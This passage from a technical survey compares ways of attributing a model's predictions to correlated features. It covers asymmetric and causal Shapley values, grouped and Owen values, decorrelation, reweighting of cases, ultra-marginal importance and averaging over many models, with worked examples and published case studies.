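Ordinary Shapley values average over every order of revealing the features. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) averages over only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. The values still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, but the method drops the symmetry condition, so two features that carry identical information no longer have to get equal credit.

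An analyst explaining model A at (1, 1) might assume that X1 drives X2. Revealing X1 then raises the expected output from 0 to 1.9, because it also raises the expected value of X2 to 0.9. Revealing X2 adds the remaining 0.1. X1 gets 95% of the credit, although the model uses the two features equally. If the analyst assumes that X2 drives X1, X1 gets 0.1 and X2 gets 1.9. The assumed order alone determines which feature dominates, and the analyst could not detect a wrong order from the model or the data.

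Knowing the true causal order does not fully determine the scores either. The paper calls the rule above the "distal" approach because it favours root causes. It also describes a "proximate" approach, which reveals effects before causes. For model A, the two approaches give opposite charts from the same causal order, so the analyst must decide whether the reader wants the root cause or the immediate one.

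An analyst who knows only part of the causal order can fix that part and average over the orderings consistent with it. Frye and colleagues did this for a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small score under the ordinary conditional version but the largest score under the asymmetric one. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, so placing it before them gives it credit for much of their contribution.

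That is useful to someone who wants to know how much the predictions depend on sex through other features, but, like the ordinary conditional score, it does not show whether the network uses the entry for sex itself.

### Setting a feature instead of observing it

Two features can also be correlated because a hidden factor affects both. Neither then comes first in the causal order, so the asymmetric method averages over both orders. For model B, this gives X2 a credit of 0.855, even though the model doesn't use X2 and changing X2 would have no effect on X1.

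Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, deal with this by changing the payoff instead of the order. Their v(S) is the expected output after somebody sets the features in S to their values, which the notation of causal inference writes as

v(S) = average of f(X) given do(X_S = x_S).

If X1 drives X2, setting X1 to 1 raises the expected value of X2 to 0.9, as before, but setting X2 to 1 leaves the expected value of X1 at 0, because changing an effect does not change its cause. For model A, the expected output is 1.9 after setting X1 alone and 1 after setting X2 alone. Averaging each feature's contribution over both orders gives X1 a value of ½·(1.9 + 1) = 1.45 and X2 a value of ½·(1 + 0.1) = 0.55.

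The table shows the results of both methods at (1, 1). The data, predictions and correlation of 0.9 are the same in every row. Each cell lists the credit for X1, then for X2. The asymmetric values are calculated by revealing causes before their effects.

| What links the features | A, asymmetric | A, causal | B, asymmetric | B, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 drives X2 | 1.9, 0.1 | 1.45, 0.55 | 1.9, 0 | 1.9, 0 |
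| X2 drives X1 | 0.1, 1.9 | 0.55, 1.45 | 0.19, 1.71 | 1.045, 0.855 |
| A hidden factor drives both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.045, 0.855 | 1.9, 0 |
| Each drives the other | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.045, 0.855 | 1.045, 0.855 |

The causal version can also separate a feature's direct effect on the output from its effect through other features. In the first row, X1 scores 1.45 for model A, of which 1 is direct and 0.45 comes through X2. X2's score of 0.55 is all direct. The model gives the two features equal weight, but X2's direct part is smaller than X1's because X2 adds only 0.1 once X1 is set. The split therefore shows how much of X1's score comes through X2, but it does not recover the model's weights.

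Heskes and colleagues also show that asymmetric values can change when an analyst adds a causal link of zero strength. Suppose a model returns 1 when two independent coin tosses differ and 0 when they match. If the tosses differ, the prediction exceeds the average by ½, and ordinary Shapley values give each coin ¼. If the analyst declares that the first coin precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, although neither coin affects the other. The causal values, which are averaged over both orders, stay at ¼ each.

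But the causal version also requires an analyst to say whether each unexplained correlation comes from a hidden factor or from features that influence each other. For model B, the answer determines whether X2 gets 0 or 0.855. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the causal structure from the data with the PC algorithm, which looks for features that become independent once others are known. With only X1 and X2, no such pattern can exist, and an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well. The algorithm also normally assumes that there are no hidden factors. For a pair of close correlates, the causal knowledge usually has to come from outside the data.

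### Genes and tumour stage

Biology can sometimes supply a causal order. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) predicted how long 845 people with colorectal cancer would live without a relapse from gene activity, tumour stage, age, gender and the side the tumour was on. They assumed that genes influence tumour stage, not the reverse, and left the order of the other features open.

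They measured accuracy with the C-index, which is roughly the share of pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5, and their best model, a kind of random forest, scored 0.754 on 169 test patients. Retraining without the genes lowered this only to 0.731, so a doctor might conclude that genes hardly matter. Shapley values divide the 0.254 above guessing as follows:

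| Features | Ordinary conditional | Asymmetric, genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, gender and tumour side | 0.033 | 0.019 |

This is a good case for an assumed order, because the order has a biological reason and the main conclusion does not depend on it. Genes already have the largest share under the ordinary version, at 51%, and imposing the order raises it to 68%. The small drop after retraining is also correct, but it measures only what genes add once a doctor knows the stage, while the asymmetric score also counts what they contribute through the stage.

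The size of the increase is less certain. About half of it comes from a feature that the researchers built by training a forest to predict tumour stage from the genes. The data record gene activity in tumours, which may change as a tumour grows, so it is less clear that the genes influence stage than it would be for inherited mutations. If stage also influences gene activity, the asymmetric score gives genes credit that belongs to the stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading the scores as causal effects without further assumptions. They did not use causal Shapley values because nobody knows whether the genes and the remaining features influence each other or share a hidden cause.

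### The cost of computing an order

Imposing a causal order leaves fewer sequences in which the features can be revealed, which can make the calculation easier. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) study data in which one feature influences all the others and nothing else links them, as when a disease causes several otherwise unrelated symptoms. Ordinary conditional Shapley values are intractable for such data, even when the model uses only one feature. Asymmetric Shapley values are tractable for decision trees, because the disease is always revealed first and the symptoms are independent once it is known.

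For more complicated structures, they group all orders in which the same features come before the one being scored, since these orders give it the same credit. A simplified version of a standard medical network had 741 billion possible orders but only about 2,000 groups per feature on average, and the program found the groups in under a second. Sampling 1,000 orders instead gave an average relative error of around 8%, with the largest errors for features whose true scores were very small.

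These results assume that the analyst already has a complete network of how the features depend on one another, and that its arrows represent causes. The exact method for grouping orders also requires a tree-shaped network. In large networks with many links, the number of groups can still grow too fast, so the analyst has to use sampling instead. The accuracy of sampling also depends on the estimates of the expected outputs.

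## Do grouping, decorrelating or averaging over models give reliable attributions?

Conditioning and causal ordering need information about how the features depend on one another, which analysts often lack. Other remedies need less of it. An analyst can score X1 and X2 as one unit, convert correlated features into independent ones before scoring them, or average the scores of many models so that the ranking doesn't depend on any one model.

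### Scoring a group as one unit

Grouped permutation importance shuffles a group's features together, so each case gets both its X1 and X2 values from one other random case. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) defines this score for any model, along with versions that retrain the model without the group or with only the group.

In the running example, a model with weights b1 and b2 makes predictions that are unrelated to the outcome after this shuffle. The mean squared error therefore rises by twice the covariance between prediction and outcome. Each feature has a covariance of 1.9 with Y, so the score is

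2 × 1.9 × (b1 + b2) = 3.8·(b1 + b2).

Only the total weight matters, and accuracy determines the total fairly well.

| Model | X1 shuffled | X2 shuffled | Both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 7.60 |
| B | 7.22 | 0 | 7.22 |
| Mirror image of B | 0 | 7.22 | 7.22 |

Across all weighted sums whose error is within 0.2 of model A's, the pair's score stays between 5.9 and 9.3, while the score for X1 alone ranges from about 0 to 7.6. Shuffling the pair together also never combines a high X1 with a low X2, but it can still create unrealistic combinations with features outside the pair.

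A high group score may only reflect the group's size. Ten unrelated features, each with a coefficient of 0.3, have a joint score of 1.8, while a single feature with a coefficient of 1 has a score of 2.

Two overlapping groups can substitute for each other, just as two features can. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of ten features. Group 1 contained noisy copies of a hidden quantity U, group 2 was nearly identical to group 1, and group 3 contained noisy copies of an independent quantity V. They trained a support vector machine to predict 2U + V plus a little noise.

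| Group | Shuffled together | Left out, model retrained | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

U accounts for four fifths of the predictable variance, but leaving out either group 1 or group 2 does not make the predictions worse. Au and colleagues also ran a search that adds the most useful group first. Over 100 resamples of the data, the search started with group 1 in 46 and with group 2 in 54.

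Merging those two groups would solve the problem, but real features rarely fall into such clear groups. Suppose the outcome is X1 + X2 + X3 plus noise, where X2 has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the others, and X1 and X3 have a correlation of 0.81. With a cut-off of 0.85, X2 belongs with both X1 and X3, but X1 and X3 don't belong together. The LOCO score is 0.88 for a group of X1 and X2, because X3 can replace most of what those two contribute, and 8.22 for a group of all three.

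*Feature Importance* (2023) proposes using a series of growing groups instead of one cut-off. The analyst computes LOCO for a single feature, adds the feature most correlated with it, recomputes LOCO for the pair, and repeats this until the group contains every feature. For X1 in this example, the scores are 0.19, 0.88 and 8.22. The series shows how much of a low score is due to substitutes, but the analyst still has to choose which group to report.

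### Group Shapley and Owen values

A group Shapley value treats each group of features as one player, so it can differ from the sum of the members' separate Shapley values. Suppose the payoff is 1 when X1, X2 and X3 are all known, and 0 otherwise. Each feature gets 1/3, so X1 and X2 together get 2/3. If X1 and X2 are grouped as one player, the group gets 1/2.

In simulations, *groupShapley* (2021) found that the two totals often differed when features in different groups were correlated or the model was not additive. With correlations of 0.87 inside the groups, the difference stayed small as long as the correlation between groups was low. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) notes that if the groups are fully independent, the choice between marginal and conditional values does not affect a group's total. For model B at (1, 1), both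 versions give the pair a total of 1.9.

The Owen value divides credit among the groups and then among each group's members. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) illustrates it with a fraud detector in which several signals belong together. It is calculated like the Shapley value, but averages only over orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively. If every feature forms its own group, the result is the ordinary Shapley value, as *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) points out.

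Grouping features can prevent one feature from losing credit just because another has many copies. Model B uses only X1, but when ten identical columns replace X2, the conditional Shapley value of X1 at (1, 1) falls from 1.045 to 0.35. If the ten columns form one group and X1 forms another, the conditional Owen value of X1 is 1.045 again, and each copy gets 0.0855. But X1 has a correlation of 0.9 with all ten columns, so many cut-offs would put it in their group, and its Owen value would then be 0.35. The credit X1 gets therefore depends on how the analyst groups the features.

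Grouping also can't correct dominance that comes from training. Model B's marginal Owen values are 1.9 for X1 and 0 for X2 whether or not the two features share a group.

### Converting features into independent ones

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, propose a calculation with three steps:

1. Convert the correlated features into new features that are independent of one another.
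2. Score each new feature by how much of the variance of the predictions depends on it.
3. Pass each score back to the original features, in proportion to the square of how strongly each original feature changes with the new one.

For normally distributed features, their main example of the conversion treats X1 and X2 symmetrically. At ρ = 0.9, it gives

X1 = 0.847·Z1 + 0.531·Z2 and X2 = 0.531·Z1 + 0.847·Z2,

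where Z1 and Z2 are independent with variance 1. Model B, 1.9·X1, becomes 1.61·Z1 + 1.01·Z2, so Z1 scores 1.61² = 2.59 and Z2 scores 1.02. The squares of 0.847 and 0.531 are 0.718 and 0.282, so the original features score

X1: 0.718 × 2.59 + 0.282 × 1.02 = 2.15

X2: 0.282 × 2.59 + 0.718 × 1.02 = 1.46.

X2 gets 40% of the credit although model B ignores it. For two normal features and a linear model, these scores are identical to Shapley values that divide the variance explained. The two features' scores add up to the variance of the predictions and differ by (1 − ρ²)(b1² − b2²). The new method's practical advantages in this case are that it doesn't need a separate model for every set of features and that Du and colleagues derive margins of error for it.

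They intend the scores to describe how information about the outcome appears across overlapping measurements. A high score does not mean that a feature is indispensable, should be selected, or causes the outcome. They want to describe the true relationship in the data, and they use the trained model only to estimate it. In the running example, the true relationship is model A, for which both features score 1.9. An analyst who estimated it with model B would get 2.15 and 1.46, so the scores would still partly reflect the choice made in training.

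The scores also depend on how the analyst makes the features independent. The framework also covers an alternative that keeps one original feature and replaces the other with the part of it that the first does not predict.

| Conversion | Score of X1 in model B | Score of X2 in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 2.15 | 1.46 |
| Keep X1, replace X2 | 3.61 | 2.92 |
| Keep X2, replace X1 | 2.50 | 2.92 |

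In the last row, the feature that the model ignores ranks first. Du and colleagues treat the conversion as part of the score's definition, and recommend reporting it and checking whether other settings change the conclusions. That is reasonable, but an analyst still needs a reason to prefer one conversion before preferring the ranking it produces.

They applied the method to data on 611 HIV viruses, with 832 features in 14 groups, to study resistance to an antibody. The leading groups described the antibody's binding site and the sugars on the virus's surface, in line with an earlier analysis that used a different score. The agreement suggests that these groups matter, but it can't confirm that the method divided credit among them correctly, because nobody knows the correct division.

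### Reweighting the cases

*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* changes how the model is trained instead. Its motivating example is the random forest mentioned earlier that ranks irrelevant features highest. The outcome is the sum of X1, X2 and noise, and three other features have no effect. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.5, and every other pair of features has a correlation of 0.8.

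The ranking follows from each feature's covariance with the outcome, which is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for X1 and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for each irrelevant feature. An irrelevant feature is therefore the better choice for a tree's first split. When X1 and X2 also have a correlation of 0.8, each feature's covariance with the outcome rises to 1.8, and they rank first.

The remedy reweights the cases at every split, separately for each candidate feature. A case gets more weight if its value of that feature is common overall but rare among cases with similar values of the other features. If the weights are exact, the candidate becomes independent of the other features. An irrelevant feature's covariance with the outcome then falls from 1.6 to 0, while X1's falls only from 1.5 to 1.

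However, strong correlation leaves few cases with the necessary combinations. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. For two normal features with a correlation below 0.5, it is

√(1 − 4ρ²)/(1 − ρ²)

as a share of the actual number. That is 88% at ρ = 0.3 and 55% at ρ = 0.45. From ρ = 0.5 upwards, the average squared weight is infinite, so the share falls towards zero as the dataset grows, and a few unusual cases decide each split.

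The method therefore lets the analyst set a minimum effective sample size, and spreads the largest weights over other cases to reach it, which leaves some of the correlation in place. In the paper's simulations, a lower minimum made the scores better at identifying the relevant features but made the predictions worse. The paper reports better importance scores than those from ordinary forests and neural networks across its simulated settings, with similar accuracy on data like the training data. The scores describe the reweighted model, so they can't explain a forest already trained in the usual way.

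### Marginal contribution and ultra-marginal importance

Marginal contribution importance, which Catav and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives a feature the largest improvement it brings to any set of other features:

MCI(j) = the largest value, over all sets S, of v(S with j added) − v(S),

where v(S) is the fall in error when a model can use the features in S. In the running example, X1 improves the error by 3.61 when nothing else is known and by 0.19 when X2 is known, so it scores 3.61. X2 also scores 3.61. Near-copies therefore keep their scores, unlike with LOCO, but the scores no longer add up to the 3.8 units of predictable variance.

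Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, show that this score can miss interactions between correlated features. Their outcome was

Y = x1 + x2 + sign(x1·x2) + x3 + x4,

where the sign term is 1 if x1 and x2 have the same sign and −1 otherwise. Each feature had variance 2. The correlation was 0.5 between x1 and x2 and between x3 and x4, and the two pairs were independent of each other. x1 and x2 should score higher because of their interaction, but marginal contribution importance gave all four features about the same score.

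The reason is that x1 can get credit for most of the interaction only in a set that contains x2, where x2 already supplies much of what x1 would otherwise contribute. With unlimited data, adding x1 reduces the error by 2.34 when the set contains only x2 and by 4.55 when the set is empty. The method uses the larger figure, which is almost the same as the 4.50 for x3.

To score x1, ultra-marginal importance first removes from the other features everything x1 could predict about them, then measures how much x1 improves a model that uses what remains. The remainder of x2 still takes part in the interaction but no longer overlaps with x1. In an exact calculation, x1 scores 5.29 and x3 4.50. In the simulation, x1 and x2 correctly ranked highest.

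The method also handles the earlier heartbeat example, where a second sensor recorded only the heartbeat N that contaminated the first. Marginal contribution importance gives the second sensor 0.5, because adding that sensor improves a model that already has the first. Ultra-marginal importance gives it 0, because removing N from the first sensor leaves the brain signal, which predicts the outcome perfectly. Yet the two coins whose difference determines an outcome both keep their full scores, because they are independent and the method has nothing to remove.

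Janssen and colleagues compared the methods on 50 genes from 571 breast-cancer patients. Ten genes had known links to the disease, and they scrambled the values of the other 40 so that those genes carried no information. Over 200 repetitions, marginal contribution importance gave every scrambled gene a median score above zero. Ultra-marginal importance correctly gave 39 of the 40 a median of zero when it used linear regression to remove the dependence, but only 31 when it used a more flexible method.

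It was also much faster: in an hour it could score about 3,000 to 4,000 features, compared with 19 for exact marginal contribution importance and 130 for an approximation. But its scores varied far more between repetitions. On a hydrology dataset with more shared information than the gene data, neither way of removing dependence fully worked.

Both methods describe the data rather than a particular model, and both give importance to features that are merely correlated with one that affects the outcome. If the outcome were 1.9·X1 plus noise, X2 would score 0.81 × 3.61 = 2.92 with either method, although it would have no effect of its own.

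### Averaging over retrained models

If half of all training runs produce model B and half produce its mirror image, the average marginal SHAP values at (1, 1) are 0.95 for both X1 and X2. Averaging can therefore even out the credit between the features, regardless of why each model favoured one of them, as long as the models don't all favour the same one.

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* proposes a procedure called DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP:

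1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree can use only 10% to 50% of the features, which forces the models to rely on different members of a correlated group.
2. Keep the models whose accuracy on separate data is close to the best.
3. Select up to 30 that differ as much as possible in which features they use.
4. Compute marginal SHAP values for each selected model and average them case by case.
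5. Check how much each feature's values vary between the models.

A simpler alternative is to train 30 models with the same settings but different random seeds, then average their SHAP values. The next table compares how stable the resulting rankings are, measured as before by their average rank correlation over repeated runs.

| Method | Artificial data, ρ = 0.9 | Breast-cancer data | Superconductor data |
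|---|---|---|---|
| Single tuned model | 0.958 | 0.376 | 0.840 |
| Average over seeds | 0.977 | 0.862 | 0.924 |
| Average over random models from step 2 | 0.976 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
| DASH | 0.977 | 0.925 | 0.964 |

On the artificial data, averaging over seeds works as well as the full procedure. On the breast-cancer data, DASH does better than seed averaging, but so does a random choice from the models that pass step 2. So most of the difference seems to come from the varied settings, and the careful selection in step 3 adds little. A single random forest reached 0.922 on the same data.

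The rise from 0.376 to 0.925 is large, but the repetitions all used the same patients and the same train-test split. Repeating the procedure on this dataset would therefore give a similar ranking, but the ranking might change with new patients. A separate experiment on artificial data varied both the sample and the training seed. Averaging reduced the variation due to training by 86% but the variation due to the sample by only 31%.

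The paper also reports that averaging improved accuracy from 0.978 to about 0.988 at ρ = 0.9. Accuracy here is the rank correlation with a "true" ranking that divides each group's importance equally among its members. The paper acknowledges that this ranking assumes the equal sharing that DASH aims to produce, so the improvement is not independent evidence that the new scores are more correct.

Splitting credit equally between correlated features is wrong when only one of them has an effect. In the paper's test of this case, described earlier, the share of the feature with no effect at ρ = 0.9 was 6.8% without averaging, 7.4% with seed averaging and 8.9% with DASH. At ρ = 0.95, its share under DASH was 17.3%. Restricting the features available to each tree forces some models to use the feature with no effect, and averaging keeps the credit it receives in those models.

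The variation index in step 5 is meant to help analysts find unstable features. It divides the spread of a feature's SHAP values by the feature's importance, so unimportant features tend to get high values whether or not they have substitutes. In the artificial data, the index had a rank correlation of −0.99 with true importance. The paper presents this as validation, but it also means the index mostly repeated the importance ranking in reverse.

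An average over models does not describe the model in use. For the refused applicant from earlier, with x1 = −1 and x2 = −1.3, averaging the attributions over B and its mirror image gives −0.95 to X1 and −1.24 to X2. X2 appears to be the main reason for the refusal, although the lender's model, B, does not use it. The paper recommends running DASH as an audit alongside the model in use and recording both rankings.

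The lender could also use the averaged model itself. If the background cases are the same, the average of several models' marginal SHAP values equals the SHAP values of their average prediction. Here the averaged model is 0.95·X1 + 0.95·X2, so its correct explanation at (1, 1) is 0.95 for each feature. It also predicts better than B, with an extra error of 0.01 compared with B's 0.19. Permutation importance lacks this averaging property. B and its mirror image have an average score of 3.61 for each feature, but the averaged model's scores are 1.99.

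### Keeping the whole distribution

A feature's average importance over many models doesn't show whether the feature was moderately important in all of them or unimportant in half. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, by Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, keeps this information. The method draws many random resamples of the data. For each resample, it finds every model in a chosen class that predicts almost as well as the best one. It then computes the feature's importance in all these models and combines the results into one distribution, weighting each resample equally.

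The resampling matters because small changes in the data can greatly change the set of good models. Across 500 resamples of an artificial dataset of 124 cases, the size of this set ranged from ten models to more than ten thousand. One feature seemed optional for good models in one resample but necessary for all of them in another.

In four simulations, the method and four of the methods it was compared with separated relevant from irrelevant features perfectly. But the ranges it produced from a single training dataset contained the true equation's importance score in about 95% of new datasets, while each alternative almost always missed the score of at least one feature. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends the method because researchers who each rely on one model can reach different conclusions from the same data.

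The theoretical guarantee assumes that as a model's accuracy approaches that of the true model, its importance scores also approach the true scores. This assumption is harder to rely on when features are correlated. In the running example, if the allowed extra error is 0.01, the weight on X1 can range from 0.77 to 1.23 at ρ = 0.9 and from −1.2 to 3.2 at ρ = 0.999. If the features are exact copies, the assumption fails because perfectly accurate models can divide the weight between them in any way.

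Donnelly and colleagues applied the method to gene activity in 14,614 HIV-infected cells, using small decision trees. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, had a 78.4% probability of an importance above zero, the highest of the 100 genes considered, which makes it a good candidate for an experiment. Donnelly and colleagues also suggest that researchers can narrow their search because most genes scored low. That inference is riskier, because a small tree needs only one of several genes that carry nearly the same information. If ten genes carried the same information, and every good tree needed that information but used only one of the genes, each gene would have an importance above zero in only about a tenth of the trees.

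The method also requires a class of models in which a computer can find all the good ones. In 2023 these classes were decision trees, linear models and their close relatives. Because each feature has its own distribution, the results, unlike a variable importance cloud, don't show which features replace one another.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Question it answers | What it assumes | Main failure |
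|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional permutation and knockoffs | What does a feature add to the others? | The replacement values are realistic | Near-copies all score close to zero |
| Conditional Shapley values | Which values make the prediction easier to guess? | The analyst knows how the features depend on one another | Features that the model ignores get credit |
| Asymmetric and causal Shapley values | How much credit does each feature get under a given causal story? | The causal story is correct | A wrong story can reverse the ranking unnoticed |
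| Grouped permutation and group removal | How much does a whole group matter? | The groups barely overlap | Overlapping groups can replace each other |
| Owen values | How do groups, and then their members, divide the credit? | The group boundaries are meaningful | Moving a boundary changes the shares |
| Disentangled importance | How does information about the outcome appear across overlapping features? | The chosen conversion suits the purpose | Another conversion can reverse the ranking |
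| Local sample weighting | Which features matter when they no longer overlap? | Enough cases have unusual combinations of values | A few cases decide the result when correlation is strong |
| Marginal contribution importance | What is the most that a feature can add to any set? | The analyst can train a model for every set | It misses interactions between correlated features |
| Ultra-marginal importance | What does a feature contribute, including what it shares with others? | The analyst can remove the dependence without losing other information | Stand-ins with no effect score highly |
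| Seed averaging and DASH | What credit do good models give on average? | Different models favour different features | The average may not describe the model in use |
| Rashomon importance distribution | How much does importance vary across good models and resamples? | A computer can find all the good models | Each of many near-copies can look unimportant |
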